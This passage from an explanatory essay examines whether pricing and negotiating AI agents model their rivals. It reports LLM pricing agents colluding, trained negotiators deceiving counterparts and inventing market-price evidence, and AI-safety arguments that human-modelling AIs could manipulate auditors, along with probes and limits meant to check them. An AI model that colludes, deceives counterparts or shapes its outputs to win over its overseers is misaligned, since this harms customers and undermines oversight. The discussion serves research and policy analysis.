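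Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices. When the instructions pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, the agents charged less, though still more than the Nash price. Language models are therefore sensitive to their settings too, and a company could unintentionally raise prices through its wording of the instructions.

Unlike a Q-table, these agents wrote notes about their rivals. Fish and colleagues analysed the notes and found that concern about starting a price war contributed to the high prices. A note about a price war contains a prediction that the rival will respond to a price cut, so it shows at least a simple explicit model of another agent. However, a language model's notes may not fully reflect how it chose its price.

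Unlike Q-tables, language models can also exchange messages. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had language models act as sellers in a simulated market where buyers and sellers post offers. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and some models tended to collude more than others. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues mention another experiment, in which competing language models divided up a market.

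These results don't show that reasoning about rivals leads to higher prices. Q-learning programs came close to cartel profits without it, and the coffee shops can reach the joint-profit price with a simple matching rule. Comparing Q-learning with GPT-4 also can't isolate the effect of modelling rivals, because the two differ in almost every other way. A better experiment would give the same language model the same numbers twice, with the second price labelled once as a competitor's and once as, say, a weather index. If prices were equally high in both cases, a ban on reasoning about competitors would do little to protect customers.

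Such a ban might still prevent some harm. A system that understands why its rivals match prices could adjust to a new competitor within a few rounds, and could propose an agreement or make a threat that its rivals had never encountered. But explicit reasoning can leave evidence. A regulator might find a plan to avoid a price war by reading an agent's notes, but to find a price war in the four numbers of the coffee shop's table, the regulator would have to work out what two such programs would do together.

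## Bargaining with one counterpart

A fitted curve still works well for a seller who makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to many anonymous buyers. Each buyer can only accept or refuse, so the seller needs only an acceptance curve, the share of buyers who accept at each price. If the item costs the seller nothing and buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, as with the monopolist's machine, the best price is 50. Half the buyers accept, and the seller earns an average of 25 per buyer.

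In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and another either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Many people refuse small shares, even though they would be better off accepting. A proposer can learn to allow for this from past refusals alone and, like a monopolist dealing with customers, doesn't need to know the reasons for them.

But a model of each buyer could add far more here than in the Texas auctions, where perfect knowledge of rivals' bids was worth about 1 per cent. A seller who knew every buyer's value could charge each one slightly less than that value and earn 50 on average, twice as much as before. The buyers' average gain would fall from 12.5 to almost nothing.

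### A buyer who refuses on purpose

A single buyer supplies all the data and can therefore choose what the seller learns. In a crowd of 1,000 buyers, one refusal lowers the measured acceptance rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, so nobody gains by turning down a good price just to shift the seller's fitted demand curve.

Suppose a seller meets the same buyer every week for ten weeks. The seller starts at 50 and cuts the price by 10 after each refusal, as a program might if it treated refusals as evidence of weak demand. The item is worth 80 to the buyer each week. If the buyer always accepts, it gains 30 a week, or 300 in total. If it instead refuses for three weeks and then buys at 20 for the other seven, it gains 420, and the seller earns 140 instead of 500. The seller's record accurately shows what the buyer did, but not what it would have done if the price had stayed at 50.

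Fitted curves can handle counteroffers if there are enough counterparts. On eBay's Best Offer system, buyers and sellers take turns proposing prices. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Green and Plunkett, who trained buying programs on records of past eBay transactions. The programs did nearly as well as a buyer could, and outperformed people by opening lower and bargaining longer. They had learned a response function whose input is the offers so far. This works as long as most sellers keep behaving as they did in the records, which is a safer assumption about thousands of strangers than about one supplier who has dealt with the program before.

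### Dividing a pie by turns

A negotiator with no crowd to learn from can try to derive the other side's behaviour from that side's situation. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two parties who take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. A party that refuses a proposal makes the next one. Both parties prefer to receive their share sooner. Let *d*₁ be the value to the first party of receiving one unit a round later, and *d*₂ the same for the second party. A patient party has a *d* close to 1.

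Let *x* be the share the first party keeps when it proposes, and *y* the share the second party keeps when it proposes. The second party can get *y* by refusing and waiting a round, which is worth *d*₂*y* now. The first party should offer exactly that much and keep the rest, so *x* = 1 − *d*₂*y*. By the same reasoning, *y* = 1 − *d*₁*x*. Putting the second equation into the first gives

*x* = (1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

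With *d*₁ = 0.9, the first party should demand 0.71 of the pie if *d*₂ is 0.8, but only 0.53 if *d*₂ is also 0.9. Tiny differences in patience matter just as much when rounds are short and delay barely reduces the pie's value. If a round's delay reduces that value by 1 per cent for the first party and 2 per cent for the second, the first gets 67 per cent of the pie, compared with 34 per cent if the two rates are swapped.

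Rubinstein also considered parties who each pay a fixed cost per round. If the first party's cost is lower, it gets the whole pie, however small the difference. With costs of $1.00 and $1.01 and a pie of $100, the first party gets $100. If the costs are swapped, it gets $1. A curve fitted to bargains with other counterparts would be little help, because it would average over this jump between $1 and $100, which depends on a one-cent difference in costs.

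The parties in this model also agree on the first offer, so a record of their bargains would contain none of the refusals needed to fit an acceptance curve. A program could still estimate a counterpart's patience from facts such as its cash reserves or deadline, and put the estimate into the formula. But the formula assumes that the counterpart makes the same calculation about the program, and someone who finds a 71–29 split insulting may refuse it. The formula also assumes that the parties do nothing else to help or hurt each other while they disagree. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) shows that there can be many equilibria if they can, as when a union may strike against a firm.

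Patience is also easy to fake. Suppose the second party's *d*₂ is 0.8 but the first party isn't sure. The first party demands 0.71, leaving 0.29. If the second party refuses and asks for 0.53, as a patient party would, and the first party believes it is patient, the second party gets 0.53 a round later. That is worth 0.42 to it now, more than the 0.29 it was offered. An impatient party therefore has good reason to refuse too, so a refusal alone doesn't show that the second party is patient. To interpret the refusal, the first party has to consider what the second party expects it to conclude, which is the kind of reasoning that the cognitive hierarchy model of the Texas bidders describes.

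### Hidden values and lost deals

In most negotiations, neither side knows how much the deal is worth to the other. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can then guarantee a trade whenever both sides could gain from one, unless an outsider pays a subsidy or someone has to trade at a loss. The theorem applies when it is uncertain whether the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, and it covers any sequence of offers and messages, as long as both sides act in their own interest.

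A procedure that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed in 1983 shows why. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If both wrote down their true figures, they would make every worthwhile trade, and their joint gain would average 16.67 per pair. But a buyer with a value of 80 who bids 70 pays 5 less whenever the trade still goes through, and the seller has a similar reason to exaggerate its cost.

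In the standard equilibrium, the buyer bids 8.33 plus two-thirds of its value, and the seller asks 25 plus two-thirds of its cost. A buyer with a value of 60 therefore bids 48.33, and a seller with a cost of 40 asks 51.67. They don't trade, although they could have gained 20 between them. Trades happen only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, and the average joint gain falls to 14.06, or 84 per cent of what was possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better in this example.

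When the parties take turns making offers, each offer is also a signal. A low bid may come from a buyer with a low value or from one pretending to have one. Waiting is more convincing than words because a buyer with a high value loses more by it. If the price is 50 and a round's delay costs 10 per cent of the gain, a buyer with a value of 80 loses 3 by waiting, while one with a value of 55 loses only 0.50. Consistent with this, Bergemann and colleagues cite a study by Backus and colleagues of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers paid less.

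### Preferences and reactions

A negotiator can estimate what its counterpart wants without modelling how the counterpart reasons about the negotiator, and this estimate can help both sides. Suppose A and B are dividing ten crates of apples and ten of oranges. A values apples at 3 a crate and oranges at 1, and B the reverse. If they split everything evenly, each gets goods worth 20 to them. If A takes the apples and B the oranges, each gets 30. To find this trade, A only has to learn that B prefers oranges, which it can do by watching what B gives up most easily.

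Researchers used annual tournaments to test programs that make such estimates. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (2012) describes the 2011 tournament, in which 18 teams entered programs that negotiated over several issues at once and knew nothing about their opponents in advance. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the performance of online opponent models in automated bilateral negotiation*, compared the leading methods to find out when opponent models are worth having. *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies* points out that an agent may predict its opponent's preferences very well and still do badly because it concedes too quickly. *Evaluating the Quality of Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiations*, a thesis from Delft, therefore measured how much an opponent model improves the outcome compared with having none.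 The studies of algorithmic manipulation and collusion do not make this comparison.

Predicting what other people will do proved essential in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for control of a map and all move at the same time, so a player who can't anticipate the others' moves can't cooperate with them. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) studies the version in which players can't send messages. An earlier program, DORA, had learned to play without data from human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone but copies of itself, because its strategies suited partners who shared its habits, which people did not.

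The remedy was to penalise the program for straying from human play. Such a penalty leads it to choose each move with a probability proportional to

how often people choose it × exp(expected gain / λ),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people in some position support an ally 80 per cent of the time and attack 20 per cent, and the program expects to gain 1 point from supporting and 2 from attacking. With λ = 1 it attacks 40 per cent of the time, with λ = 5 it attacks 23 per cent, and with λ = 0.2 it attacks 97 per cent. Programs with this penalty predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did, and played much better. Cicero, which Meta also released in 2022, could exchange messages. According to Bergemann and colleagues, it reached human-level play by combining a language model with a planner that proposed joint moves.

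The model of human play in the version without messages was fitted to game records. It gives the likely moves in each position but not the reasons for them, so it is closer to a very large response function than to an explicit model of anyone's aims. DORA failed because it lacked data about people, and adding more data fixed the failure without a theory of how people think.

### Knowing what the other side wants

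Language models can now negotiate in ordinary language, and they are often good at working out what the other side wants. Experiments in 2026 found that this brought them surprisingly little. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of a language model negotiate the sale of a car, with ten terms including price, colour and warranty. In some runs, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each side's result is on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal:

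| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better. The seller's decline is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that it gained. Its written reasoning showed that it understood the buyer's priorities, but it used them to accommodate the buyer, often asking for nothing in return. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Requiring agents to name something they wanted in exchange for each concession didn't make deals more efficient, and among informed agents it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 per cent.

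Knowing the other side's limit can be a disadvantage. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer and a seller of cheap groceries each sent a message and a price in every round, for up to six rounds. They traded halfway between the two prices once the bid reached the ask. In some trials, one side knew the other's limit, while the other side knew only a range. With all five language models, the uninformed side took more of the gain, between 58 and 70 per cent on average, although theory predicts that the informed side should take most of it. In about two-thirds of trials, the uninformed side opened with a price that the other side could not accept, and the informed side gave way, so ignorance worked like a commitment to a tough position. This result may depend on the set-up, since each model played only against itself and the range was always the same width relative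 to the possible prices.

Other models may also misread their counterparts more than these did. *Mind or Message?* (2026) examined 160 negotiations in which the agents nearly always reached a deal but lost 20.5 per cent of the available joint value. In 76.6 per cent of deals, they failed to make the most of an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. The agents were better at predicting the beliefs their partners would report than at inferring the hidden facts behind those beliefs. Their estimates of a partner's preferences also shifted when only their own stakes changed.

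### Predicting the next reply

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, measured separately how well a language model inferred its counterpart's preferences and how well it predicted the counterpart's next action. They used a small model with 4 billion parameters and four negotiation games, including haggling over second-hand goods and agreeing a job contract. Before training, the model inferred preferences correctly 62 per cent of the time, but predicted the next action correctly only about 54 per cent of the time. When they told it to write down the counterpart's preferences and likely reaction before each move, its average score fell from 0.454 to 0.353 on a scale from 0 to 1.

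Training worked better than instructions. A copy that learned from a larger model's moves alone scored 0.500, and one that also learned from the larger model's written inferences and predictions scored 0.546. This suggests that explicit reasoning about a counterpart adds some value of its own, about as much as copying good moves does. Among the trained versions, those better at predicting the next action also tended to earn more, while accuracy about preferences made little difference. This is only a correlation, and a version that trained more successfully might have improved its predictions and its earnings separately.

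A response function predicts how a counterpart will reply to a particular offer. An agent could learn one from transcripts without representing the counterpart's aims, as the eBay programs did, although Hua and colleagues' agents learned theirs together with written guesses about those aims. The result therefore supports predicting reactions well more than it supports modeling the counterpart's mind in detail.

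Simple tactics can also be very effective. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five language models. The most successful seller opened far above its cost and then lowered its price gradually, which brought it both the largest share of the gains and the most deals. Buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. Bergemann and colleagues interpret the winning tactic as price discrimination. The seller finds out which buyers will pay more by making offers and seeing who gives in. It charges those buyers more than the ones who resist, so it collects some of the gain it would miss by posting a single price of 50.

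People can lose money to a better negotiator without noticing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, sold the same item for $2.68 more than one running on the smaller Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20. Employees rated the fairness of the deals almost identically whichever model had represented them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. The experiment can't show whether the stronger model earned more because it understood its counterparts better, because it was also more capable in other ways.

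### Deception that comes with profit

The strongest link between earnings and deception comes from training for profit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, rewarding it only for its share of the gain. When they trained it as a buyer who knew the seller's limit, the price moved in its favour by about 45 per cent of the available gain. As a seller it gained a similar amount, and in one version the average price was higher than the item was worth to the buyer. Another language model rated the agents' honesty from 0 to 4, and training lowered the buyer's rating by 0.35 and the seller's by up to 0.72. When they trained one model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the total gain fell by up to 14 per cent of what was available.

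The reward did not refer to deception or to modelling the other side. The untrained models also misled counterparts whose limits they knew, but earned less than half of the gain. Deception was therefore not a reliable result of knowing more, or a reliable source of profit, until training selected the profitable kinds.

Hua and colleagues found something similar in a buyer that haggled over second-hand goods. Before training, the buyer revealed its target price in 53 per cent of its messages. After it learned from examples, it did so in only 1 per cent, while references to market prices rose from 4 to 30 per cent. The game contained no information about market prices, so the buyer had invented some of these references. Keeping a target price private is ordinary bargaining, but invented evidence could mislead a person into a bad deal.

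People can also write deception into an agent's instructions. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that then took part in about 120,000 negotiations. The agent that claimed the most value tricked its counterparts into revealing their positions. Its counterparts rated it among the worst 4 per cent to deal with, which kept it from winning overall. The winner prepared carefully, including analysing the other side's priorities. It reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations, ranked above 93 per cent of agents for value claimed, and was rated highly by its counterparts. Friendly agents generally made more deals but got less from each. So a model of the counterpart can also serve honest bargaining, at least where the rules reward a good reputation.

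Limiting what agents can say may prevent more deception than limiting what they know. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues let agents exchange only prices, the trained buyer's advantage fell from 22 per cent of the available gain to 1 per cent. But the trained seller relied on aggressive prices instead of words. Without messages, it still got high prices when it made a deal, but it closed only 2.5 per cent of negotiations, down from 63 per cent with messages.

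### Replacing the haggling

Much of the difficulty comes from the exchange of offers and messages, so one response is to remove that exchange. A neutral platform could fix a price, one side could make a single final offer, or both could submit sealed bids. Each turns the negotiation back into a problem that can be solved with a fitted curve. For example, a buyer choosing a sealed bid needs to know only how often sellers ask each price, which it can learn from past rounds.

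The example with costs and values spread evenly between 0 and 100 shows what this gives up:

| Procedure | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 50 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 75% |
| One final offer by the seller | 8.33 | 4.17 | 75% |
| Sealed bids, trading halfway | 7.03 | 7.03 | 84% |
| One final offer by a seller who knows the buyer's value | 16.67 | 0 | 100% |

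A fixed price of 50 realises 11 per cent less gain than sealed bids do. Free bargaining between two self-interested parties with hidden values can't beat sealed bids, so it could add at most that difference. The platform doesn't have to find exactly the right price. At 70, the parties would still get 63 per cent of the possible gain. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' groceries experiment, a fixed price of $2.10 for a kilogram of rice would have lost none of the gain. The seller's minimum was always at most $2.10 and the buyer's maximum at least that, so they would have traded every time.

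The bottom row shows both the case for modelling the counterpart and the case against it. A seller who could infer the buyer's value exactly would double its gain and make every worthwhile trade, but would leave the buyer with nothing.

A single fixed offer loses more when there are several issues. In the fruit example, an even split gives up a third of the joint value. A can recover it by offering B a menu of two packages, either five crates of each fruit or all ten crates of oranges. B takes the oranges, and both end up with 30. A needs to know only its own value for each package. With ten terms, as in the car sale, the full menu would be far too long, and A would need at least a rough estimate of B's priorities to shorten it.

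Fixed rules also need someone who can enforce them. The seller in the weekly example would have earned 500 instead of 140 by holding its price at 50, but only if the buyer believed that it would. If the item had been worth just 45 to the buyer, holding at 50 would have earned the seller nothing for ten weeks. Two firms that can trade only with each other may also disagree about which rule to adopt. In the table, the seller does best by making the final offer and the buyer does best with sealed bids, so they would first have to bargain over the procedure.

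## The proposal to restrict an AI's models of minds

In one-to-one bargaining, a model of the other party can be very useful, but a system can also use it to deceive them. Some AI safety researchers have proposed that powerful systems should have no detailed models of minds. They were writing about AI far more capable than a pricing program and did not discuss elasticities, so applying their arguments to fitted curves is an inference.

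### The behaviorist genie

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called an AI with restricted models of minds a "behaviorist genie", where a genie is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, describes an AI kept from modelling minds in more detail than "some whitelisted class of models". The AI could be very good at reasoning about materials and machines, but it would have only crude, approved models of people, other AIs and itself.

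Such a system would be less able to manipulate its programmers or improve itself. It would also be less likely to commit what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". A very detailed simulation of a person might be conscious, and the system could make the simulation suffer.

Arbital describes two designs. In one, the AI detects when a problem is about to require a model of a mind and switches to an approved model. It would have to detect this even when modelling things that people merely affect, including every market price. In the other, the AI can't improve itself, its designers know all its algorithms, and human monitors approve each new subject it may model. The monitors would have to be constantly vigilant. If the AI tried to open a new area of human modelling every second, they would have 86,400 requests a day to check.

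### Thoughts on Human Models

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, make a broader case for caution about any AI that models human preferences, thinking or behaviour. Their main argument is about independent audits. Suppose a city asks an AI to design its transit system, and officials first test the AI on invented cities, where its designs look good. This is strong evidence that the designs are good if the AI knows nothing about what people find convincing. But if it has a model of what people approve of, the designs may look good because they suit the officials.

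They also argue that software bugs are more dangerous in a system that models people. If a bug reverses the sign of a system's goal, a system meant to solve puzzles fails to solve them, but one meant to give people what they want might pursue what those people most want to avoid. They think a system with an accurate model of people would need only a small design change to manipulate them. A system that predicts people might also develop parts that pursue their own goals, because people pursue goals, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a little risk. They don't consider their case decisive, and mainly want more research on useful systems that don't model people.

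### An elasticity as an approved model

An elasticity is a natural candidate for the whitelist. A simple demand curve consists of two numbers, the sales at some reference price and the elasticity. If a program records each to three digits, it can distinguish at most a million curves, far too few to describe what a person believes or fears. The copper planner's slope is just as simple. It gives the planner no way to choose figures that its supervisors would find convincing, so the supervisors can audit its buying plan independently.

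An elasticity still contains some information about people, because it measures how easily they can go elsewhere. Suppose a hotel room costs $40 a night to provide, and most guests have an elasticity of 3. The Lerner rule gives a price of $60. If the hotel fits a separate demand curve for people who book after midnight and finds an elasticity of 1.5, the rule gives a price of $120. Someone who books late because they missed a train therefore pays double, even though the program has no representation of the missed train.

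A separate acceptance curve for each customer would go further, because it would estimate the most that customer will pay, which is what a negotiator most wants to know. A whitelist would therefore have to specify whom a curve may describe as well as how many numbers it may contain.

### Usefulness and oversight

A commenter on the Arbital entry objects that people are unlikely to accept such a large loss of usefulness for safety, and that if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is already deeply wrong with it. The second objection has less force against a two-number curve, which cannot represent thoughts about people. The loss of usefulness depends on the market. It would have been tiny for the Texas generators but large for a seller bargaining with one buyer.

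Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a different objection in a conversation with Garrabrant (transcribed in Bensinger 2021, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*). An AI trained only on people's judgments of its results learns little about those people, but it may reach the results by strange and dangerous methods. Shah would therefore have people judge its methods too. The AI would inevitably learn about people from this feedback, so a ban on human models would rule out a kind of oversight that could make the AI much safer.

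Garrabrant granted that this was a real drawback. He replied that overseers might learn to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people, but that it would be much harder to tell whether an AI thinking about people is trying to help or manipulate them. A complete ban on human models might therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation alone. The two agreed that the approaches carry different kinds of risk. Shah thought the plan with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work, while Garrabrant wanted researchers to explore both.

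The disagreement nearly disappears for a small fitted curve. Supervisors can read all its numbers, compare its forecasts with actual sales, and use it without giving it any information about themselves. Shah's objection becomes strong again if the curve is expanded into a network too large for anyone to read.

Shah also argued that the task matters more than the method of training. An AI that does physics needs to learn little about people, while one that does sales or marketing needs to learn a lot. Pricing is closer to sales. Kumar and Garrabrant say that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. Records of prices and wages contain much more. The American wage data, for example, show that employers like round numbers, and a flexible enough program would learn this even if no one wanted it to.

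### From two numbers to a network

A firm may make its curve more complicated to get better forecasts. Suppose a seller starts with a curve that has two numbers and adds one for each of ten rivals' prices. A person can still check all twelve numbers, and none of them represents a rival's reasons for changing its price.

Adding memory is a bigger step. The coffee shop's table of four numbers used only the last round's prices, but that was enough for the shop to sustain high prices by punishing price cuts. A recurrent neural network has a more flexible memory, a list of numbers that it updates after every observation. Training determines what these numbers record, and they may come to describe other agents.

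*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a cooking game. A recurrent network made soup with a partner and was rewarded only for the cooking. Partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the network could tell its partner which of these to do. The researchers then used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict some fact from a network's internal numbers, to predict the partner's speeds. Its predictions were no better than chance at the start of a game, but became more accurate as the network saw more of the partner's work. When the researchers swapped in a partner with the opposite strengths halfway through, the network changed the partner's tasks.

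The probe was much less accurate for a network that had trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't assign their tasks. It was even less accurate for that network than for one that had trained with only one partner. A price-maker resembles the network that could assign tasks because its own actions change what others do, although cooks who share a reward differ from rival sellers.

Competing interests don't seem to prevent this kind of learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained networks with memory against many different players, without a built-in model of the others. The networks learned to work out a good response to a new player during the game. This made them vulnerable to extortion, and the pressure they put on one another led them to cooperate, which among sellers could mean high prices.

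The largest step is to train one network on many markets. *TradeFM* (2026) describes a network trained on billions of transactions in more than 9,000 American stocks. It has 524 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Nobody knows the rules real traders follow, so it is hard to check what such a network has learned about them. In *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?*, Acero (2026) therefore trained smaller networks of the same general kind on simulated markets.

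One of these markets mixed random traders, traders who followed recent price moves (trend-followers), traders who bet against those moves, and market makers. The network saw only anonymous orders and learned to predict the next one. A probe could still estimate the share of trend-followers with an *R*² of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The same method achieved 0.52 with 22 standard statistics about the orders and 0.42 with an untrained network. The network had learned what kinds of trader were present without being trained to identify them. Because these simulated traders followed fixed rules, the result shows that the network represented their habits but does not show that it could represent a trader's beliefs.

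In a simpler simulation without individual traders, Acero also varied the number of market conditions in the training data while keeping the total amount of data fixed. A network trained on one set of conditions failed in new ones, while a network trained on 256 sets predicted new ones almost as well as possible. Training on many markets therefore seems to matter more than having more data from one.

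### A theorem about general agents

These experiments show that networks can learn about their surroundings without anyone intending it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently general agents must learn about their surroundings. In that paper, a world model gives the probability *P* that an action in one state of the world leads to another particular state.

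The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state, and the probabilities never change. It must be able to pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to *n* steps. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate *P* with an error of at most

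√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, a tester offers the agent choices. Suppose a rival matches a price rise 30 per cent of the time. The tester asks the agent to make the rival match either at most *k* of its next 100 price rises or more than *k*. A capable agent aims for the likelier outcome, so as *k* increases, it switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" at around 30. The tester can therefore estimate the 30 per cent from where the agent switches, even if the agent has never stated it. With δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error to 7 percentage points for goals of 101 steps and 2 points for goals of 1,001 steps.

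Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on an agent in a small simulated world with 20 states. The method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, although the agent failed completely at some goals.

Most pricing programs don't meet the theorem's conditions, because they pursue only one goal, profit. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model. A seller that uses a fitted curve to maximize each day's profit separately resembles such an agent. The theorem is more relevant to a general AI system that also trades. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world, choose partly at random or can achieve fewer kinds of goals. A designer therefore can't avoid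 the result by adding randomness to the agent's choices.

The theorem implies a model of other agents only in a weak sense. If rivals are part of the agent's world, its world model must include how they respond, such as the 30 per cent chance that a rival matches a price rise. That is a fitted reaction, the third of the four levels of knowledge. A rival may match 30 per cent of price rises because this maximizes its profit, or because a programmer wrote a random rule. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to tell them apart. Rivals that learn also violate the assumption that the probabilities never change, unless what they have learned counts as part of the state of the world. The agent usually can't see what they have learned.

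Richens and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. A pricing system that has to keep working after rivals' costs change would therefore need some causal knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't have to be about minds. Coffee shop B, for example, passes on half of any increase in its costs, and a program could use that fact without representing how B reasons.

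### Looking for a model of minds

A designer who wanted to allow a large network but forbid models of minds would need a test for such models. Researchers have found many signs of them in networks that nobody designed to have them. Mohan (2026), in *IRumAI*, trained a network to play Indian rummy and found with a probe that it had formed an implicit model of the opponent's hidden hand from public draws and discards. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports on a network trained on the behaviour of agents in a simple grid world. A probe's accuracy at naming an agent's current subgoal rose from 30 per cent to about 50 per cent halfway through the network's layers.

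A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model uses such information by changing its internal numbers. They gave Llama-3-70B stories about two characters who each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of them believed a container held. They then copied internal numbers from the model's processing of one story into its processing of a second. In one pair of stories, the correct answers were coffee and tea, but the altered model answered beer, because the copied numbers encoded a drink's position in the story and beer was in that position in the second story. The effect was consistent across 80 cases, so the model was using this information to answer questions about beliefs.

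However, the parts of a model that track beliefs may not be specific to beliefs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models Prakash and colleagues used. Some of its components respond when a character's belief is out of date because something moved while the character wasn't looking. Largely the same components respond to an outdated photograph, or to a copied variable in Python code that keeps its old value. When the researchers added the activity pattern for outdated photographs to 22 of these components, the model's answers to questions about beliefs shifted by 23.2 units on their scale, slightly more than the 20.9 units from the pattern for beliefs.

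Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has parts specific to beliefs. But if a designer removed the shared components to prevent it from modelling minds, the model would probably get worse at code too. A network that has learned to track outdated stock records might also learn to track outdated beliefs with little further training.

It is also unclear what should count as a model of a mind. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that a system can pass the standard false-belief test by using the simple rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Such a system can predict people without representing what anyone believes.

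A probe that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the information is absent. It may be present in a form that a simple formula can't extract, or the tester may not have thought to look for it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that language models' representations of other people's beliefs change with irrelevant details of the prompt, so a test with a single wording could miss them.

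Positive results also need controls. In Acero's simulated market, a probe estimated the share of market makers with an *R*² of 0.81 even from an untrained network. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore compares a trained network with an untrained one. In a simple poker game, a probe could identify the trained network's opponent, but did little better than chance with the untrained network.

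### Limits a designer can impose

If a curve is small enough, a supervisor can count its parameters instead of using a probe. But the limit has to be very low. On one of Acero's simulated markets, a network with 150,000 parameters predicted orders almost as well as possible, and Mohan's rummy player had about 580,000, so a limit of a million would block very little. A limit of a few dozen would allow little more than a demand curve that includes rivals' prices, but it would still allow the coffee shop's table and a price impact curve that makes manipulation look profitable.

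Restricting a program's inputs is less reliable if it has a memory. In another version of the cooking game, Mon-Williams and colleagues let the network see only its own position and what it was carrying. It could not see its partners, which in this version varied in how error-prone they were. After training with varied partners, it made an average of 9.43 soups per game with new ones. A network trained with one partner made 5.8, and one without memory made 1.08. The first network could adapt to partners it never saw because their work affected its own results. A seller with a memory could similarly learn about hidden rivals from its sales.

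Removing the memory as well would block much of this, but the program would perform somewhat worse. Which inputs the designer removes also matters. Without customers' names, personal records and messages, a program can't single out a person or learn which words persuade. Hiding rivals' prices is riskier for customers, because sellers that ignore one another can end up charging too much.

A cap on trade size limits harm directly, whatever the program knows. If the copper planner could order only 10,000 tonnes, it would raise the price by $200 instead of $1,000, though its surplus would fall from $50 million to $18 million. A cap may also make a program less likely to learn models of other agents, since the network that couldn't influence its partners learned least about them. That is a guess based on one cooperative game, and even a small trader can profit from predicting a large one, as the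 arbitrageur does when a fund sells a block of shares. The cap would also have to cover all of a program's orders over time and all copies of the program, or the planner could evade it by placing five orders of 10,000 tonnes.

If people refit the curve, the program can't add variables or learn new tactics by itself. In Texas this would have cost little, because a three-day-old curve earned nearly as much as perfect foresight. But a shop with 100,000 products would need about 42 full-time employees to spend one minute per product per week, and they would probably start approving changes without reading them.

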